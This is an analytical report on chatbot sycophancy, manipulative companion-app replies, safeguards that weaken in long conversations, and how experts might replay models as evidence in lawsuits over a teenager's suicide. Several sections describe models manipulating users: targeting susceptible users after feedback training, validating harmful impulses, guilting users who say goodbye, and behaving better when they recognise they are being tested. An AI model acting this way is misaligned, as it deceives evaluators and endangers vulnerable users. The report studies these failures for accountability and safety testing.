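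The result also depends on whose approval is measured. Suppose another user hates being contradicted, and would give the candid reply 0.1 and the flattering one 1.0. Even at a weight of 0.2, the flattering reply now scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.66. A model that could recognise this user would earn the most reward by flattering him and being candid with everyone else.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of targeting experimentally by training a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, the users wanted to do something harmful, such as give in to a drug habit, and rated the chatbot more highly if it supported them. The model behaved safely at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging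 the harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users rated replies this way, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

The researchers tried two fixes. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of that data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

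The experiment shows that training on approval can have this effect, but not that it did in ChatGPT. The model was small even for 2024, and its users were simulated. It also received background notes implying that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, a much clearer cue than most real people give. ChatGPT's stored memories could contain similar cues, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT used them this way.

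More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that sycophancy also varies with the subject of a conversation. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in May 2026, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. A possible explanation is that quality is hard to rate when there are few facts to check, which would give approval more influence. The figures would also fit other explanations, such as users arguing back more when the subject is personal.

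### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence that approval signals can distort a real product comes from OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback and memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example above, that would be like raising w, although OpenAI has not published the real weights. The company also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

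OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly gave good results. Its standard evaluations looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used to train the model. If the training had taught the model to win approval by being less candid, that would have looked like an improvement in the trial.

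Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and the Model Spec discouraged it. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

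The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's two public explanations differ in emphasis. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and admitted that the replies had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later it gave a fuller account of its training and testing, acknowledged possible risks to mental health, and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It also said it had come to realise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

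Plaintiffs have quoted the phrase about disingenuous replies many times, often without its context. Lawyers for Adam Raine's family present it as an admission about GPT-4o in general, as does Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Florida's complaint also uses it to argue that sycophancy was a designed feature. But in the preceding sentence, OpenAI specified that it was discussing "this update". Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update came out, so it can't have contributed to his death. The update was also in use for less than a week, which is too short to explain conversations that went on for months.

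The families still have an argument about the earlier versions. OpenAI's staff had been worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and one of its developers later called the model "insufficiently aligned", according to the technology news site The Decoder. Neither fact establishes how sycophantic Adam's version was. Internal tests of that version and rerunning it on the same kinds of messages would help.

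### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke its rules. The company also said that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

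OpenAI did not explain why safety training degrades. One plausible reason is that a chatbot is trained to continue text, so it tends to follow the pattern of the conversation so far. After several hundred messages, the user's words and the chatbot's own replies make up most of the text it is continuing. If the developer did most of its safety training on short exchanges, the chatbot has also had little practice in breaking such a pattern.

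The model can also fail to connect one message with another. A question may look harmless until someone reads it alongside what the user wrote an hour earlier, or in another chat last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company retrained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over time. It also began using a separate model to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use for a limited period. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 per cent. The company did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent of replies or from 60 to 90.

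Adam's family alleges that OpenAI knew about the weakness and hid it. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-5, shows that GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but only 73.5 per cent when they used longer dialogues. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. The drop is large, but the two tests may also have used different questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The family's claim depends more on when OpenAI found out. In August 2025 the company said only that it had learned of the problem "over time", which could mean before or after Adam's death.

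Chat logs can help distinguish sycophancy from safeguards that wear down in long conversations. If the model was sycophantic from the start, harmful validation should appear even in new, short chats. If its safeguards wore down, harmful replies should appear mostly late in long chats, after the model had handled similar messages properly. People often write more desperate messages as a conversation goes on, which complicates the comparison, but trained readers could account for this by comparing replies to messages of similar severity.

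### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

A goodbye is a convenient place to look for engagement-seeking behaviour, because the user has just said he wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded to one. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked the replies for six tactics, including making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something he would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and pretending to hold him back physically.

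| App | Replies to a goodbye that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for five apps. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app included as a contrast, which would lower the average to 31 per cent. The researchers also refer to "1,200 real farewells" in their summary, but simulated users sent all of them, and only the apps' replies were real.

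In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to a specially built companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, but enjoyment did not. The experiment shows that such replies can keep people in a conversation they had meant to end, although an extra minute and a half of chatting is not an injury.

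It is much less clear why the apps produced these replies. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers concluded that they were part of the apps' default behaviour. That does not mean an employee wrote the tactics or a company trained its model to keep people talking. On Character.AI, users create many of the characters, and a melodramatic character might cling to someone because its creator described it that way, or because the model learned from fiction with similar characters. The result for Flourish suggests companies can avoid the behaviour, though Flourish also differed in other ways, such as having no paid extras at the time.

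The researchers did not test general assistants, so their audit is not evidence about ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers rely on replies in which ChatGPT expressed concern about suicide and then offered to keep talking, and on the growing number of messages. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they allege the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, then abused the trust this created. OpenAI responded that it focuses on product safety and has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. It had said in August 2025 that "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention", and that ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions.

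Some of OpenAI's other documents make that denial harder to assess. The company has said that it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new model on a small group, although this need not mean time spent. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. The paper is evidence of a commercial ambition to replace some human contact, but it does not show that OpenAI used a training signal that rewards longer sessions. The company's records might show whether it did. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged.

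### Human-like personas

Companion apps give their chatbots human-like personas. Replika, for example, advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares". A general assistant would probably show some human manner even if its developers never decided to add it, because the model learned from text in which people write "I" and comfort one another.

OpenAI also deliberately shaped ChatGPT's manner. In the year before May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it instructed ChatGPT to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings and gave examples of sympathetic wording. It also turned on memory by default, so ChatGPT could seem to know a user who came back the next day.

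The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI intended these features to create psychological dependency. They quote ChatGPT telling Adam that it would be there with the "same voice, same stillness, always ready". That line goes well beyond ordinary politeness, and a teenager might easily have read it as a promise. But most people would want a chatbot to be kind when they are upset, so sympathetic wording is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to make users dependent.

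A plaintiff may not need to prove such a plan if a developer can reduce attachment through training. After OpenAI updated GPT-5 in 2025, the share of its replies that met the company's standard on emotional dependency rose from 50 to 97 per cent in OpenAI's tests, The Decoder reported. That result makes it hard to argue that a friendly model must also encourage people to rely on it. It doesn't show how much of Adam's attachment came from the chatbot's persona rather than from its memory, its flattery or its availability at two in the morning. Researchers would have to vary one feature at a time to separate these effects.

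### The claims about rushed testing and looser rules

The Raines' lawyers trace the failures to decisions by OpenAI's leaders. They allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Citing press reports, they say this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also quote an employee who said the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The lawyers for Michael Lines make the same claim and appear to quote the same remark, so their complaint adds little new evidence on this point.

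OpenAI's public answer to the lawsuits, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), is more general. The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts came out in court, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. It also mentioned new tests that simulate extended mental health conversations. These matter because a model can pass a test of single questions and still fail in a conversation that lasts for weeks.

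The evidence of haste in OpenAI's 2024 testing doesn't show that anybody cancelled a test that would have caught ChatGPT's replies to a suicidal teenager. The staff who described the testing as "squeezed" belonged to the preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks. If they had too little time, that reflects badly on the launch, but the plaintiffs would still need to find such a test in OpenAI's plans, or show that a careful developer would have included one.

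The lawyers' other main claim is that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, which said ChatGPT should give people space to feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. Ostrovsky (2025) reported these allegations in TIME when the family amended its complaint in October 2025. The lawyers argue that the new rules were contradictory because ChatGPT had to keep talking about suicide without ever making it more likely.

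The full text of the rules is less damaging to OpenAI than the lawyers' summary. The 2024 version also told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources. The lawyers leave this out of their introduction but quote it later. The 2025 version still said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The 2022 rule covered requests for harmful content, and it isn't obvious that it applied to a boy who wrote that he felt lonely. OpenAI also gives a different history of its training. It says it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy since early 2023, which is more than a year before the lawyers say it abandoned flat refusals.

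A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had intentionally trained ChatGPT not to cut off these conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. That decision is defensible, because ending the chat could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The lawyers say the real motive was engagement, but they would need internal messages or testimony to prove it.

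The plaintiffs would also have to connect the written rules with the model Adam used. After publishing a new rule, a developer still has to train the model to follow it, and the training may fail. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update even though its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Plaintiffs would therefore want to know which version of the rules OpenAI used to train each model, and how the model's replies changed afterwards.

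### When a failure is a design choice

Some of the worst replies in these logs probably surprised the people who built the model. But OpenAI chose the reward signals, the tests a model had to pass and the date of release. A failure becomes a design choice in the ordinary sense if the developer could have chosen differently before the harm occurred, and the alternative would probably have prevented the replies in question without making the product much less useful. (The legal definition of a design defect is narrower and more technical.)

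The April 2025 update easily meets this description. OpenAI had a less sycophantic version, which it restored in about a day, and it could have added a sycophancy test before the launch instead of afterwards. This helps a plaintiff who used ChatGPT during the few days the update was live much more than it helps Adam's family, who need to show that there was an alternative to an earlier version.

Some later safeguards are harder to use as examples because they depended on newer technology. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, a change it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The company said these models apply safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But OpenAI's example, GPT-5-thinking, did not exist when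 Adam died, so his lawyers would have to show that one of the company's earlier reasoning models would also have answered him more safely.

Safety summaries are a better comparison, even though OpenAI didn't announce them until May 2026. ChatGPT was already storing memories about its users in early 2025, but OpenAI was using them for personalisation. Experts could disagree about whether OpenAI's models at the time would have written reliable notes about risk, but the basic function already existed. The summaries also seem to have had little downside for other users, since OpenAI found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without them.

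The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have made it stop conversations about suicide in the same way. The comparison shows that OpenAI could build firm refusals, but ending a conversation about suicide could mean abandoning someone in crisis, a risk that doesn't arise when ChatGPT refuses to copy a book. A more realistic alternative is a chatbot that keeps talking, refuses every time to give dangerous details and keeps directing the user to other people. OpenAI says it was already training ChatGPT to do much of this, so the dispute would be about whether it did enough to make that training keep working in long conversations. The most useful internal document would be one from before April 2025 in which an employee proposed a specific fix and estimated its cost, and a manager turned it down.

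## Testing whether the model repeats the behaviour

Chatbots choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. A harmful reply in a chat log could therefore be a rare accident or something the model would have written nearly every time. Nobody can tell which from the log, because it contains only one reply to each message. An expert can test this by running the model many times on the same messages and counting the harmful replies, then doing the same with a safer design that the developer could have used.

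### Setting up the test

The expert has to recreate the original conditions as closely as possible, using the same version of the model, the same system instructions and stored memories, and the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. In newer cases, the version can change in the middle of a chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a different model for a single sensitive message (quoted in Willison, 2025). An expert who tested only the user's usual model could be testing the wrong one for the messages that matter most.

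The system instructions can also change the result. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with such problems by changing the system instructions on its website, claude.ai. Testers who used the models without those instructions could therefore get worse replies than people using the website. Plaintiffs might cite this as evidence that a developer can sometimes make a model safer without retraining it, which would make it harder for the developer to argue that no safer alternative was feasible.

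The simplest test is a set of single questions. These are cheap and easy to repeat, but they leave out the user's earlier messages. In a simulation, a second model plays a user with a particular history and keeps talking for many turns. In a replay, the expert gives the model a real log up to a chosen message and samples many next replies. Anthropic used all three methods to test how its Claude models handled suicide and self-harm, and published the results in December 2025.

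| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message showing clear risk | 97.2% appropriate | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation with an older Claude model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The tests used different scenarios, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that had tested Opus 4.1 only with single questions would have had little reason to worry about it. The Raines' lawyers allege that essentially the same thing happened with GPT-4o.

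Replaying the logged conversation comes closest to answering the question in a lawsuit, but it can be unfair to the alternative design. A model treats the earlier replies in the log as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Replaying only the last message therefore tests whether a safer model can recover from another model's mistakes, which it might never have made. Starting from several earlier points in the log reduces this problem. But once the alternative gives a different reply, the user's real next message no longer fits, because it was a response to the original reply. To continue the conversation past that point, the expert needs a simulated user.

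The test method can change which model looks safer. In simulated conversations, Anthropic's three newest models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. When Anthropic replayed real conversations that might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had trained to push back more.

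Somebody then has to score the replies, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. A grading model can score thousands of replies, but clinicians need to check a sample. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) used an automated judge on 48,540 simulated conversations. A majority of the human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, for a kappa of 0.667.

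Clinicians also disagree about which replies are desirable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often they called a reply undesirable. At 74 per cent agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if each of two clinicians objected to half of the replies, but only 0.19 if each objected to a fifth. An expert witness should report both the percentage agreement and kappa, along with the scoring guide the clinicians used.

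### An invented replay

Suppose both sides in a lawsuit agree to replay one message, in which a user told a chatbot that he had decided to end his life. An expert samples 100 replies from the disputed model, and clinicians judge 18 of them harmful. An alternative design produces 3 harmful replies out of 100 to the same message.

With only 100 samples, the true rates could be somewhat higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

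(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of harmful replies, n is the number of replays, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 12 to 27 per cent for the disputed model and 1 to 8 per cent for the alternative. The observed shares differ by 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 24, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

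This would be strong evidence that the alternative was safer at that point in the conversation. The developer could object that 82 of its model's 100 replies were harmless, but people in crisis rarely send only one message. If a user sent ten similar messages and each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 86 per cent with the disputed model and 26 per cent with the alternative.

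These figures do not show that the chatbot caused the user's death. He might have acted in the same way after a safe reply, and the replay contains no information about his illness, his family or what else happened that night. Nor is 18 per cent the probability that the chatbot was responsible, though a lawyer might mistakenly present it that way.

The result also applies only to one moment in one person's log. Another plaintiff couldn't rely on it, and an expert who wanted to describe the model in general would need messages from many users. Sampling ten replies to each of ten users would give a less certain answer than calculated from the formula, because replies to the same person tend to be similar.

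Grading mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If a grading model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model would appear to give harmful replies about 3 per cent of the time. In this example, clinicians could check the grading by reading all 21 replies judged harmful and a sample of the other 179.

### OpenAI's before-and-after results

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Later that month, it published an estimate that the update had reduced replies that broke its guidelines in live traffic by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and in difficult conversations about psychosis or mania, and by about 80 per cent in conversations about emotional reliance. It also published results from using a grading model to compare the new version with the August one, and from asking clinicians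 to compare the new version with GPT-4o.

| Subject | August GPT-5, automated score | October GPT-5, automated score | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

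The automated results for psychosis and emotional reliance probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. When questions are chosen because a model fails them, almost any change to the model will raise its score. Two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had showed smaller gains, from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent for messages about suicidal intent and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent for requests for instructions. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its progress, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the company's own definitions.

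The clinicians' ratings are more convincing, and they matter more for the lawsuits because they cover GPT-4o. But OpenAI gave only relative reductions, without the starting rates, and the comparison doesn't establish that the company could have built the safer model before Adam Raine died.

OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. This suggests that developers can reduce the weakness OpenAI acknowledged in August, at least when users ask for self-harm instructions, as they did in the test.

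### Replaying delusional conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to a courtroom replay. It uses 589 excerpts from the logs of delusional conversations in the earlier coding study, covering 18 of that study's 19 participants and mostly drawn from chats with GPT-4o. The researchers gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages, asked for a reply, and moved on to the next message in the original log. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour.

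Surprisingly, GPT-4o showed less harmful behaviour when Moore and colleagues ran it again. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, appeared in 86.2 per cent of the replies in the original logs but 50.3 per cent of GPT-4o's new ones. Sycophancy fell from 62.2 to 35.5 per cent. This is partly because the researchers had chosen excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. Their replay also lacked ChatGPT's system instructions and memory, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o.

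The same thing will happen in a lawsuit, because plaintiffs naturally choose the worst moments in a log. The expert should therefore compare the alternative model with new replies from the disputed model rather than with the original log. For example, GPT-5.4's score of 15.6 per cent for delusional behaviour should be compared with the 50.3 per cent for new replies from the original model. That is still a large improvement.

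Plaintiffs may be more interested in GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI released it before GPT-4o. It scored only 32.3 per cent for delusional behaviour, so a plaintiff suing over delusions could reasonably argue that a safer design already existed. But it discouraged harm in only 13.2 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 per cent in the original logs and 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, so a family suing over a suicide probably shouldn't rely on it.

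Failures also became more common as the earlier conversation got longer. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. In a separate analysis, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. An expert who replays only the last 20 messages may therefore underestimate how often the model would have failed in the full conversation.

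### Scripted and simulated users

Other researchers write the user's messages themselves. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) contains 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, arranged in pairs in which one conversation states a problem openly and the other only implies a similar one. A grading model scores whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, enables harm or offers a safety intervention. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), 15 models received the same 30 messages from a simulated user who gradually develops psychosis. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses matched conversations that vary delusional content and distress separately, which can help show which of the two a model handles badly.

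A fixed script makes models easy to compare because they all get the same messages. However, the simulated user becomes more delusional whatever the chatbot writes, so a script can't show whether a better reply would have helped. Even a simulated user who reacts to the replies may be more articulate than real users, or quicker to accept good advice.

*VERA-MH*, a public test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, uses simulated users with different levels of risk, some of whom only hint at it. According to *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the scoring covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly and takes suitable action, such as providing crisis resources. A chatbot could therefore score badly even if it gave out a hotline number many times, because it never asked what the user was planning.

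*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checked the grading model against six clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company whose staff helped design the test, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. The conversations also stopped after 20 turns or 4,000 words, so they can't reproduce weeks of heavy use like Adam Raine's.

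### Results for current models

By 2026, models were responding much better to people in obvious danger, but they still sometimes struggled when a user brought up suicide through fiction or roleplay. Transluce, an independent AI testing organisation, found this by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. It made the simulated users more realistic using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support.

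OpenAI now tests for this kind of ambiguity, using self-harm conversations in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it ran these conversations with and without a safeguard similar to its safety summaries, and reported significant gains with the safeguard on every set. It also reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the scores are not estimates of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

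Later that month, OpenAI published a wider test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts and described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company said that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, although people also ask chatbots about stress, relationships and how to support someone else. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on this test and on simulated users who try to provoke bad replies.

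Outside testers have been less positive about teenagers' use of chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) noted that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still rated the overall risk to teenagers as unacceptable. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the same group gave ChatGPT for Teens that rating in October 2026 after finding failures in five areas. These ratings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, since a model can be safer than its predecessor and still fall short of a child safety group's standards.

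### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better if it recognises that someone is testing it. OpenAI looks for "verbalised metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how people will grade or monitor it. The company acknowledges that awareness of testing limits what its alignment evaluations can establish. Those evaluations mostly concern matters other than mental health, but the same problem could easily affect tests that simulate a suicide crisis.

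Real logs can also contain clues that the model is being tested. To protect the people in *DelusionEval*, the researchers replaced their names with invented ones. These sometimes included professional titles that looked odd in a casual chat, and Moore and colleagues warn that a model might have noticed. In a lawsuit, the expert could avoid this by using the original text under a protective order.

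A newer model may appear to behave better than an older one partly because it is better at recognising tests. The expert could check for this by making the conversation look more or less like a test and seeing whether the replies change.

### Retired models and what a court could preserve

These tests require access to the disputed model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users can no longer repeat an old conversation with it in the app. Moore and colleagues could still test a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface, but that doesn't recreate the ChatGPT that Adam used, with its system instructions and its notes about him. Outsiders have even less chance of testing the short-lived sycophantic update of April 2025.

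A family needs to test the version of the model that was running on a particular date, and published scores are a poor substitute. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. OpenAI can keep old versions at least for a while, since in October 2025 it ran new tests on the August version of GPT-5, which it had just replaced.

A court could order OpenAI to preserve the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, for every version that a plaintiff used. The order would also need to cover the software that runs the model, the dated system instructions, the temperature settings, the stored memories, and the records showing which model wrote each reply. Without these, an expert might have the right model but be unable to recreate the product the plaintiff used. The order would also need to include separate safety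 classifiers and their thresholds, because they may have blocked some replies or let them through.

Storing the model is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the model runnable is harder, because it may depend on particular chips and software that the company wants to replace.

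A judge could let an expert run the replays on OpenAI's own computers under a protective order, because both California and federal discovery rules allow a party to test or sample electronic information as well as copy it. The plaintiffs therefore don't need a copy of the model's weights, which OpenAI will probably object are a valuable trade secret. The two sides could agree beforehand on the messages, the number of samples, the alternative design and the scoring guide, so that neither could keep running tests until it got an answer it liked. The court could also order OpenAI to preserve the original results of its safety tests, including the replies, in case the old model no longer runs by the time a judge allows the replay.

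## Showing that chatbot behaviour can harm mental health at all

A replay can show that a model often encourages delusional or suicidal users. Whether such encouragement can make users worse is a separate question, called general causation. If the plaintiff's experts can't establish general causation, a lawsuit over one person's death may never reach a jury.

Researchers test whether chatbot behaviour can harm mental health by comparing people who were exposed to it with similar people who weren't, so they first have to define the exposure. The plaintiffs object to particular behaviours, such as validating a delusion, so they don't need to prove that chatbots in general are bad for people. The fair comparison is with a chatbot that behaves better. A study of all users could also miss suicides that a chatbot caused, because it would find no effect on average if the chatbot had prevented equally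 many.

The kind of study matters as much as the comparison. A case report can give reason to suspect harm. A cohort study, which follows a group over time, can show whether a problem is more common among heavy users, but those users may have differed from others from the start. A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. The trials so far have mostly measured loneliness, mood and judgement, while the evidence on suicide and psychosis comes mainly from individual cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and describes the link between problematic use and psychiatric symptoms as a correlation.

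### Cases and clinical records

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, includes at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Journalists rarely have the full medical history, and relatives may not know what else was happening in the person's life.

Doctors know more about their patients, but they still can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis had another likely cause, substance use. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, and not the main one. A case like this would be stronger evidence if the patient had improved after giving up the chatbot, relapsed on returning to it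 and improved again after stopping. Doctors look for this pattern when they suspect a drug reaction. With chatbots the pattern would still be ambiguous, because the patient might have gone back to the chatbot as a result of the relapse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that reports of "AI-associated psychosis" can suggest how the harm might happen but can't establish that it does.

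Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions. His group has since searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including likely misspellings, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

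As an estimate of the risk of harm to chatbot users, 38 out of 54,000 is probably too low, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and staff didn't routinely ask. The other figure, 38 out of 126, is probably too high, because staff would be more likely to mention a chatbot that seemed to be causing trouble. Harmful cases became more frequent in the notes over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff.

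Aarhus University acknowledges that the study does not document a direct causal link. Østergaard nevertheless argues that doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a reasonable basis for advising patients, since an unnecessary warning does little harm. A plaintiff, however, has to show that the harm is more likely real than not.

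### The deaths to expect anyway

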